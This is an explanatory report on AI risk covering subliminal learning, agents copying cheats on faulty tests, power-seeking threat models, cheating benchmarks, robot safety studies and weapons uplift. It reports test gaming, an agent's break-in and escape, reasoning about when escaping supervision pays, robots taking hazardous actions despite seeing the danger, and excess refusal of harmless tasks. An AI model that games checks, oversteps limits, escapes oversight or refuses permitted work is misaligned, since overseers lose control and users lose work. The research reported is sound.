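Developers often train models on text from other models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can pass on a trait even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the work in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded outputs that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

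In one test, the student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before this training and up to 50.4% afterwards. The researchers got the higher figure only when they began the conversation with the standard instruction used in training, which tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The rate was about 13% without that instruction, because the name in it had become a cue for mentioning wolves.

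Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA that takes little compute, and was strongest when the add-on was neither very small nor very large. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. That is reassuring for developers who train whole models, but the conclusion may not apply to every case. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI does not publish. A love of wolves is also a harmless trait, and a harmful one might transfer more or less easily.

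Traits can also pass between models more openly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models learned to mention goblins and other creatures. OpenAI fine-tuned new models on the earlier models' output, and several models became fixated on creatures.

Agents can also learn bad conduct from one another while working, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

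When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

A recorded cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that cheating is approved. The approval matters, because agents copied the same code much more often when it was labeled "accepted". Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Similarly, in OpenAI's July incident, an agent went ahead with a break-in after another agent posted its approval.

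Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall rate on the first problem from 30% to 12%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

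The agents' parameters stayed fixed, so this was not learning in the sense of the other four origins. The behaviour could fade quickly. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The behaviour could become permanent if a company trained its next model on work that the faulty check had accepted.

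### Two causes and two paths to catastrophe

The five origins classify dispositions by where they come from. An older classification, in *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), sorts published accounts of catastrophe from misaligned AI by technical cause (the kind of training error that produced the disposition) and by the path to catastrophe. Kenton, Shah and their colleagues worked at DeepMind, where Shah later led the paper with the four areas of risk.

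They distinguish two technical causes:

- Specification gaming: the developer's feedback on the training data is wrong somewhere. Feedback is right if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-meaning AI system would do.
- Goal misgeneralisation: in a situation unlike those in training, the system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. This can happen even if all of the feedback was right.

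The water company's agent is a case of specification gaming, because its developer rewarded closed tickets whether or not anyone had fixed the fault. The agent could also have learned the wrong goal if the developer had rewarded only real repairs, in a practice system with no way to silence alarms. Every repair would have stopped an alarm, so the agent could have learned to stop alarms rather than to make repairs. If it had, it would silence alarms once it had a real login. Correcting the reward would not help, because the reward was already right. The developer would have to train the agent in situations where it could stop the alarm without repairing the pump.

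The two paths are misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gains power to help it reach an unintended goal, and the interaction of many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop using. Five accounts in the review combine both technical causes and lead to power-seeking. The DeepMind group thought this was the most likely route if misaligned AI caused a catastrophe. They found no published account in which goal misgeneralisation leads to catastrophe through many interacting systems.

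The line between the two causes is less clear in practice. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a failure counts as specification gaming if even one reward among millions was wrong, whether or not that reward had any effect, a drawback they acknowledge. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* argues that some of the accounts need finer distinctions than these two causes. The five origins also don't all fit the two causes equally well. Gaming the score and sabotage both involve wrong feedback. Narrow training starts with wrong feedback on one subject, but the resulting behaviour spreads to others, where it looks more like misgeneralisation, although Uuk and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment shows a coherent goal at all. With the lists of numbers, the feedback was harmless and the trait appeared elsewhere. Imitation is the hardest to place, because pretraining rewards a model for correctly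 predicting a villain's next line, which is what the developer asked for.

### Why many goals could lead to power-seeking

Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The path to harm through power-seeking rests on this argument. A system could seek power or survival without valuing either for its own sake. For example, a system whose goal is to close support tickets has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not close any more tickets afterwards.

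A simple case shows why this could hold for many goals. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves it a choice of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome is among the nine with probability 9/10. With 99 other outcomes, the probability is 99/100. Uuk and colleagues summarise a more general result that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021: for most reward functions, an optimal agent seeks power by keeping its options open.

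One objection to the proof is that developers do not pick goals at random. In the simple case, a tenth of the possible goals favour shutdown, and training could aim for exactly those. The proof shows that power-seeking is common among possible goals, not that it is common among the goals training produces. It also applies to agents that act optimally, which current models often do not. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like acquiring a resource to serve a goal, but most of OpenAI's agents already had an acceptable answer, so a habit of collecting answers explains the break-in at least as well as a plan does.

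The risk of failure can also deter an agent from seeking power. Suppose an agent's goal is to close tickets, and it closes 95% of them under supervision but would close all of them if it escaped. If it would close none after a failed escape, trying to escape is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 95%. An agent with a modest goal and watchful supervisors therefore has good reason to behave. This deterrent weakens as systems become more capable, because their chance of escaping rises. Good behaviour from a system too weak to escape is therefore poor evidence of how a more capable system with the same goal would behave.

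On a rival account, training can reward deception directly, because developers train models on human approval and people sometimes approve of answers that mislead them. This account doesn't depend on the instrumental argument or require the model to have a long-term plan. But a model that misleads each user separately is far from causing a catastrophe. The danger is greater if companies let such models run much of the economy, and that case belongs under the path of many interacting systems.

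How convincing this is depends heavily on how much weight one gives to theory. Victoria Krakovna, one of Kenton's co-authors, is mainly concerned about misaligned power-seeking. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she estimates that her view of AI risk rests about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

### A stable tendency or a role?

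Much of the empirical evidence comes from contrived tests. A researcher tells a model that its operator is about to replace it, makes a harmful act the only way to prevent this, and records whether the model commits the act. A model trained on fiction may recognise the setup as a fictional scene and supply the ending such stories usually have. The result would then reflect its skill at continuing stories, and it might behave quite differently in an ordinary office.

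Uuk and colleagues' October 2026 review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They then checked how their judgements would change under stricter or more lenient scoring.

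| Researchers' own verdict | Properties | Effect of stricter scoring | Effect of more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception | No change | Rises to highly plausible |
| Weakly plausible | Agency | Falls to speculative | Rises to highly plausible |
| Weakly plausible | Reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, goal misgeneralisation | Falls to speculative | No change |
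| Speculative | Autonomous replication | No change | Rises to weakly plausible |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness | Falls to highly implausible | Reverses to weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" here means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations; it is not an estimate of probability. No study earned the top score for whether its findings hold outside the laboratory. On self-preservation, the review notes that one study of 16 models made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, and that role-playing and obedience to instructions remain possible explanations. It also cites Summerfield and colleagues, who compare such work with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did.

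The review is already out of date, since its studies cover models only up to mid-2025. It rates situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. Yet in April 2026 an agent in one of AISI's sealed test environments identified the institute by name. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but the verdict was still no stronger than "weakly plausible".

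The role-play objection is strongest for dramatic scenarios about shutdown and survival. It is much weaker for cheating on ordinary work, which gives the model no dramatic story to act out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks with shortcuts that could arise naturally, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating can also persist when the prompt discourages it, although a model that was only playing the part its prompt suggested should stop. MIRI lists results from a task on which a model gamed the score in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% after the request "Please do not cheat", and it rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

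Emergent misalignment suggests that having a harmful tendency and playing a harmful role partly overlap. The fine-tuned models do seem to play a villain, but they do it by default, in answer to ordinary questions. A model that reliably takes up a harmful role has a harmful disposition, and a technician it injures is hurt just as badly whether or not it was playing a role.

"Disposition" is still a reasonable word if we specify the conditions under which the behavior appears. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, because solubility describes what happens in water. Similarly, Vaid's agents had a weak tendency to cheat when alone and a very strong one after seeing an accepted cheat, a difference that a single cheating rate for the model would not show. The role-play objection then becomes a practical question about which conditions a test shares with deployment. A coding task with a faulty test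 shares many of them, but a staged shutdown shares few.

### How much current models differ

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing such rates in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report how often each model cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
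|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst for cheating.

The ranking partly depends on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a benchmark, CheatBench, in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must therefore have cheated more than 39% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. The two organisations may have tested different versions. Vaid notes a similar reversal in another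 team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The tests' results are more consistent at the extremes. Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's cases, 4.1% of Gray Swan's and 11% of CheatBench's, while Grok models were above 50% on both benchmarks. Such large differences between capable models suggest that a model can be capable without cheating heavily. AISI's researchers likewise found no link between cheating and capability, and they attributed cheating to how developers train and align their models.

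Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If an agent meets 100 separate opportunities to cheat and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

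## Control of physical machines

When a model controls a physical machine, a bad decision can injure someone before anyone has read the model's output. This kind of control, called embodiment, covers three situations that differ in how well people can test the system beforehand.

A company may build a machine around an AI system, such as a driverless car or a delivery drone. The company chooses the sensors, the software and the brakes, and can test them together. In other cases, somebody connects a general-purpose model to a machine that the model's developer may never have seen. An AI system can also send commands over a network to industrial equipment, such as a water company's pumps, which engineers designed for human operators or simpler software. The system may have no information about the equipment beyond the readings from a few gauges.

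The second situation was barely practical until recently. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude needed about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy later repeated the exercise with Opus 4.7 working by itself (*Project Fetch*, 2026). In under ten minutes, it finished four tasks that had taken the faster human team three hours. It still failed to bring back the ball, a task that required steady corrections as the ball rolled off course.

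A general model can also steer a robot arm directly, without any robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19% for the best of the 40 specialised robot systems on the public ranking. GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time with the same controls.

### What changes when output becomes motion

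An AI that controls a machine, such as a robot arm, can harm people without anyone acting on its output. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose harms only someone who follows the advice, and that person may notice the mistake. At the water company, the harm still depended on the technician loosening the fitting herself. If the agent had opened a valve while she stood beside it, her judgement could not have protected her.

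Physical harm, such as a severed finger, is also harder to undo than the deletion of a file that an operator can restore from a backup. Monitoring that finds a bad action afterwards is therefore less useful for a robot than for an office agent, unless it prevents the next one.

People also have less time to intervene when an AI controls a physical machine. OpenAI responded to its September escape within 20 minutes, which is fast for a network incident, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 29 metres every second. Speed also makes crashes worse. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, notes that freeway collisions are more severe than those on ordinary streets. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has about 3.4 times as much at 65 miles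 per hour as at 35.

Switching a machine off may not make it safe. A drone that loses power falls on whatever is below it, and a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that British rules require a drone to be able to land safely if it fails or loses its connection. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's problems have included robotaxis shutting down during a San Francisco power cut.

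A machine's physical form also limits the harm it can do. A robot arm can hit only people within its reach, a factory can put a fence around it, and nobody can copy it in seconds as they could a program. These limits are weaker for a fleet of vehicles, because thousands of them may run the same software and repeat the same mistake.

### Classifying the risks

Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place it in the overlap between robots and AI agents, since most industrial robots lack an agent's autonomy and most agents have no body. They admit that the term is partly marketing. The water company's agent perceived little more than an alarm, so it fits their definition poorly, even though it could start a pump.

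They sort the risks into four classes:

| Class | Risks | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Purposeful harm; accidental harm | The machine can hit, cut or run into people |
| Informational | Privacy violations; misinformation | Moving sensors can record people where fixed cameras and microphones do not reach |
| Economic | Lost jobs; inequality; concentration of power | Owners can automate physical work as well as office work |
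| Social | Discrimination; unclear liability; lack of transparency and trust; unhealthy attachment; transformation of society | Bias can lead to injury, and physical presence may deepen attachment |

Perlo and colleagues classify risks by what the harm affects. This works well for finding gaps in the law, which is their purpose. They found a serious lack of rules on all three economic risks, whether for conventional robots, driverless vehicles or software agents. The classification works less well for choosing safeguards, because only the physical class separates intended harm from accidents, and accidents include everything from a broken motor to a misaligned goal. They also acknowledge that many of the risks are extensions of those from AI without a body.

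Two technical surveys classify risks by where the failure starts. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) uses the stages of perception, cognition, planning and interaction. *From bits to atoms* (2026) uses layers of the system: physical interaction, connecting software, decision-making algorithms, and the cloud services and data behind them. If a household robot set an aerosol can on a hot hob, Perlo and colleagues would classify this as accidental physical harm. An engineer would also want to know whether the robot failed to recognise the can, recognised it but did not foresee an explosion, or received a tampered command, because each fault needs a different repair.

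### Language models in charge of robots

In an early test, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to judge tasks for a robot without carrying them out. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* lists 31 tasks that could be used against people, including theft, blackmail and taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. A chatbot failed if it called any harmful task acceptable or feasible, or any impossible task feasible.

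| Chatbot | Harmful tasks called acceptable | Harmful tasks called feasible | Impossible tasks called feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All four chatbots accepted the removal of the mobility aid. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes, which amounts to it. The first column is the most useful. The second criterion, feasibility, mixes a judgement of difficulty with a willingness to help, because a chatbot that calls theft feasible may simply be right about what a robot can do. The models are now old, and Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt once. They argue that one dangerous failure is enough to keep a robot out of service, as it would be for an aircraft part.

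Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured whether models can plan separately from whether their plans are safe. Their benchmark has 12,279 planning tasks, and they tested 23 models on a harder set of 1,044. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The prompt does not say which actions are dangerous, and a program rather than another AI model checks the plans. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks but gave dangerous plans for about 28%. Some of these dangers were social, such as interrupting a church service, so the 28% is not a rate of injury.

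Among 18 models with published parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by about 27 percentage points, but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5 points. The rate of plans that were both workable and safe was very close to the product of the two shares. It follows that the rate of workable but dangerous plans is roughly:

workable × (1 − avoids danger)

For the smallest Llama model tested, this is 0.5% × 58.6%, or about 0.3%. For the largest, it is 52.5% × 48%, or about 25%. The larger model gives far more safe plans, but also far more dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. Caution can improve, however, as three commercial models that reason before answering avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, compared with at most 57% for the models with published parameters.

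A model's text responses to hazardous requests may not predict what it does when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for step-by-step directions, and 84% when the prompt said that they controlled a robot and asked for a plan. But when they moved the grippers directly, they refused 19% of the time on a simulated robot and 18% of the time in 612 trials on a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

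The models refused mainly when told to mix two cleaning products or to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, though stabbing a doll hurts nobody. They almost never refused the burner task, and they complied in 174 real-robot runs without once mentioning pressure, explosion or fire. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports the same pattern from tests of six models on four of these tasks, but it shares instructions and equipment with Sun and colleagues' study, so it is not independent confirmation.

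Sun and colleagues found several reasons in the transcripts. Most often, a model misidentified the object, as when two OpenAI models mistook the doll for a bag. Other models identified the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen to it. In a few runs, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll and went ahead, although it had refused the same act in every text sample. Better vision would fix the misidentifications but not this last problem, which comes from the model's disposition.

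Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, made the comparison more carefully by giving the model the information that reveals the hazard in every setting. The eleven tasks pair an ordinary request with a danger in the scene, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. Six models faced each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, in 11,480 episodes altogether. Overall, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm, but the average hides a sharp split:

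| Model | Chat | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% in all settings | No trend |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less in all settings | No trend |

Only the first three have published parameters. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. Models also dropped their refusals more often when controlling the arm. When a scripted operator insisted without adding any information about the hazard, models complied in 22% of cases when controlling the robot step by step, compared with 10% in chat. The two GPT models never complied in 1,131 such episodes. Almost all of Claude's unsafe actions in step-by-step control came after the operator insisted.

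The GPT models' caution extended to harmless tasks. They left 20% and 28% of these unfinished in step-by-step control, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. Some of this was due to the simulator, since 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks followed a failed movement. The GPT models also usually declined hazardous tasks even when the scene included a safe way to do them.

Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, with different results. It rarely acted unsafely in Alt's study, but in *Inspect Robots* it refused at most 5% of the time for every hazard except the doll. Alt's models called ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and could often read about the danger in a label or a record, while Sun and colleagues' models had to steer grippers from camera images. That may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because giving Sun and colleagues' models a list of the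 objects did not make them more cautious. Both studies used few tasks, and Alt's used no real robot. Both indicate that a model's refusals in chat are poor evidence of what it will do with a robot arm.

Since models often detect the danger, Alt suggests a separate monitor that checks each pour or placement against the records before the robot moves. DeepMind's "shields" are the same idea. The monitor would work even if nobody could explain why the model went ahead.

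### Driverless cars

The best record of physical harm from an AI system in ordinary use comes from Waymo. Fortune reported in November 2026 that in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. An earlier update, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes, covered 220 million miles and showed the same 82% reduction, along with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The comparison counts every crash a car was involved in, whoever was at fault.

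The company did the analysis, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Waymo (2025) found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rare. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have fewer than three in 270 million, so one crash more or less would change the comparison substantially. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and its human benchmarks are for surface streets rather than freeways.

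Waymo's cars have had trouble with construction zones on freeways, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes. Waymo stopped freeway service in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June because of the problem, and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. The company says the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

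The ban and the 82% are compatible because cars with a low average injury rate can still have a particular weakness, and a construction zone puts workers on foot beside fast traffic. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that such a car can identify everything on the road and still fail to understand the context. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a software fault can affect a whole fleet. CBS News describes another recall in December 2025, of about 3,000 cars, after several had passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. One software correction can also reach every car, although the November incidents came after Waymo had already tried to correct the fault.

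We can't infer much from this about a general-purpose model connected to a robot arm, because Waymo's cars do one job in places the company has studied. Nobody has a comparable record for household robots that run on language models.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots have a longer record. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* identifies 41 deaths involving robots in the US census of workplace deaths, fewer than two a year. In 78% of cases the robot struck the worker, often during maintenance, and 83% of cases involved robots fixed in one place, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*.

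*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents in severe injury reports to the US safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mostly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in fractures of the legs and feet. For scale, *Electrical Contractor* gives a total of 70,206 severe injury reports of all kinds from 2015 to 2021, and notes that reporting is incomplete.

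These counts show how moving machines hurt people, and they suggest that maintenance deserves special care. They don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so they can't show whether robots are safer than the human work they replaced. They are even less informative about AI, since most of these machines repeated fixed movements. A fence protects workers well from a robot that always makes the same movement in the same place, but it is less useful when the robot is meant to work beside people. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about three quarters of claims involved robotic arms in workspaces that people shared with them.

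### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon is built to cause harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), a person activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks a target. A drone that flies itself to an area but waits for a person to pick the target and order the strike is not autonomous in this sense. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may know what type of target it looks for but not whom it will hit or when.

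Such a weapon can therefore do harm its users did not intend as well as harm they did. Suppose that, working as designed, it kills a soldier who has just dropped his rifle and raised his hands. International law protects him from the moment he surrenders, but recognising surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context, which is also difficult for driverless cars. Perlo and colleagues, who deal mainly with civilian uses, divide harm into purposeful and accidental, but their division leaves unclear which kind this is. Training a model to refuse does not help when the developer wants it to attack, so the limits have to come from commanders and law.

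The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area of operation and the time the weapon stays active, and would require a reliable way to deactivate it. The limits on target, area and time reduce the number of situations the weapon can encounter, much as Waymo's mapping does for its cars.

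On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, according to Al Bayan, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing law was enough. The convention under which they met works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate".

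The agreement does not yet ban any weapons. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called it a "watered-down mandate", though Switzerland considers it progress that the major military powers are helping to write a text at all. Activists in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armed drones that can strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. If they are right, two years is long enough for armies to adopt the weapons before any rules exist.

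### Does a catastrophe require robots?

Robots are only one way an AI system could act on the physical world. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that can only produce text and acts through the people it persuades. Human rulers have needed little physical strength to kill millions, because others carried out their orders. Arsenals, laboratories and power grids already contain the machines needed for a catastrophe, and a pathogen spreads without any machine. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait for capable robots before worrying about catastrophe.

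The opposing argument is that an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop running. Its chips need electricity and cooling, both the chips and the power stations need repair, and people do nearly all of this work. A system that planned ahead would therefore have reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them.

An AI system without people to maintain it would last only as long as its weakest essential part. If a hypothetical data centre lost 5% of its machines each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years, which might be long enough to build robots. But the electricity would probably fail far sooner without people to supply fuel and mend the lines. To keep running, the system would need to already have enough working robots to run a good part of an economy when it lost human help.

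Current models are a long way from that. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, Astra succeeded on 4% of tasks that required precision. It never inserted tubes into a rack and built a tower in only 2% of trials, while the best specialised system succeeded 59% and 79% of the time. Astra did much better on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction. Replacing a faulty part in a power station takes both kinds of skill, in conditions less tidy than a simulator's. Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.5, so the gap may close quickly. A general model could also direct specialised controllers instead of doing the fine work itself.

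An AI system's dependence on people gives them limited protection. The system would need some people's work, which it could buy or compel, and it could control a society without killing everyone in it. Dependence also protects people only if the system plans for its own survival. It doesn't protect them from a system that plans badly, or from a group like Aum Shinrikyo that uses AI to kill and doesn't care whether the AI keeps running.

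The two arguments therefore concern different outcomes. AI could cause mass death or seize power without robots, because people and existing machines could be enough, but replacing humanity for good would require robots or some other way of doing the physical work. Companies have commercial reasons to build the robots anyway. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the law should allow embodied systems to build more such systems, and they find little policy on the question. A government that wanted early warning could track how much of the work of running power stations, chip factories and robot plants still needs people.

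## Harm that passes through people

Until machines can do more physical work, many of the ways AI could hurt people will include a step that a person carries out, such as a technician loosening a fitting at a water company. A person may take that step because they want to cause harm, because an AI system has misled them or is paying them, or because they have come to rely on the system.

| The person's role | Do they want the harm? | What AI contributes | Who can best interrupt it |
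|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Knowledge, speed or labour | The developer, suppliers, police |
| Someone persuaded or deceived | Usually not | A false or one-sided picture | The person, or a colleague who checks |
| Hired worker | Usually not | Money and instructions | The worker, the hiring platform, the bank |
| Someone who relies on AI | No | Errors, or a habit that wears away skill or judgement | The developer, an employer, family |

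The roles can overlap, since an AI agent may lie to the person it hires, but they need different safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may stop an attacker who asks it for help, but it does not protect a patient whose doctor has lost the skill to work without the software.

### Attackers and the idea of uplift

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an influential early classification, sorts AI-assisted attacks by whether they threaten digital, physical or political security. The World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world* gives examples of each. A digital attack might use AI to research a victim and write a fraudulent message in the style of someone they know. A physical attack might make self-driving cars crash, and a political one might spread fabricated images to sway opinion.

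The division indicates which specialists should respond, such as network defenders or election officials, but many attacks fall into more than one category. The car crash starts with a computer break-in, and the fraudulent message works by persuasion. Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the World Economic Forum that the danger to cars was serious but not new, because anyone who turned all of a city's traffic signals green today would also cause a disaster. Similarly, in any AI-assisted attack, AI adds only what the attacker could not have done without it.

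Researchers call that difference uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define weapons uplift as how much a model improves a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, beyond what public tools provide. The comparison group in such studies usually has internet access, so a model that repeats a published procedure provides little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers on human performance use the word neutrally, for any measurable gain from AI.

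### What the biology trials found

Uplift is large when the task is to write or calculate something. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed internet-only experts on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices if they took longer. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

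The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for non-experts who wrote laboratory plans. Their odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. A ratio of odds sounds larger than the change in probability it describes. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, then 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

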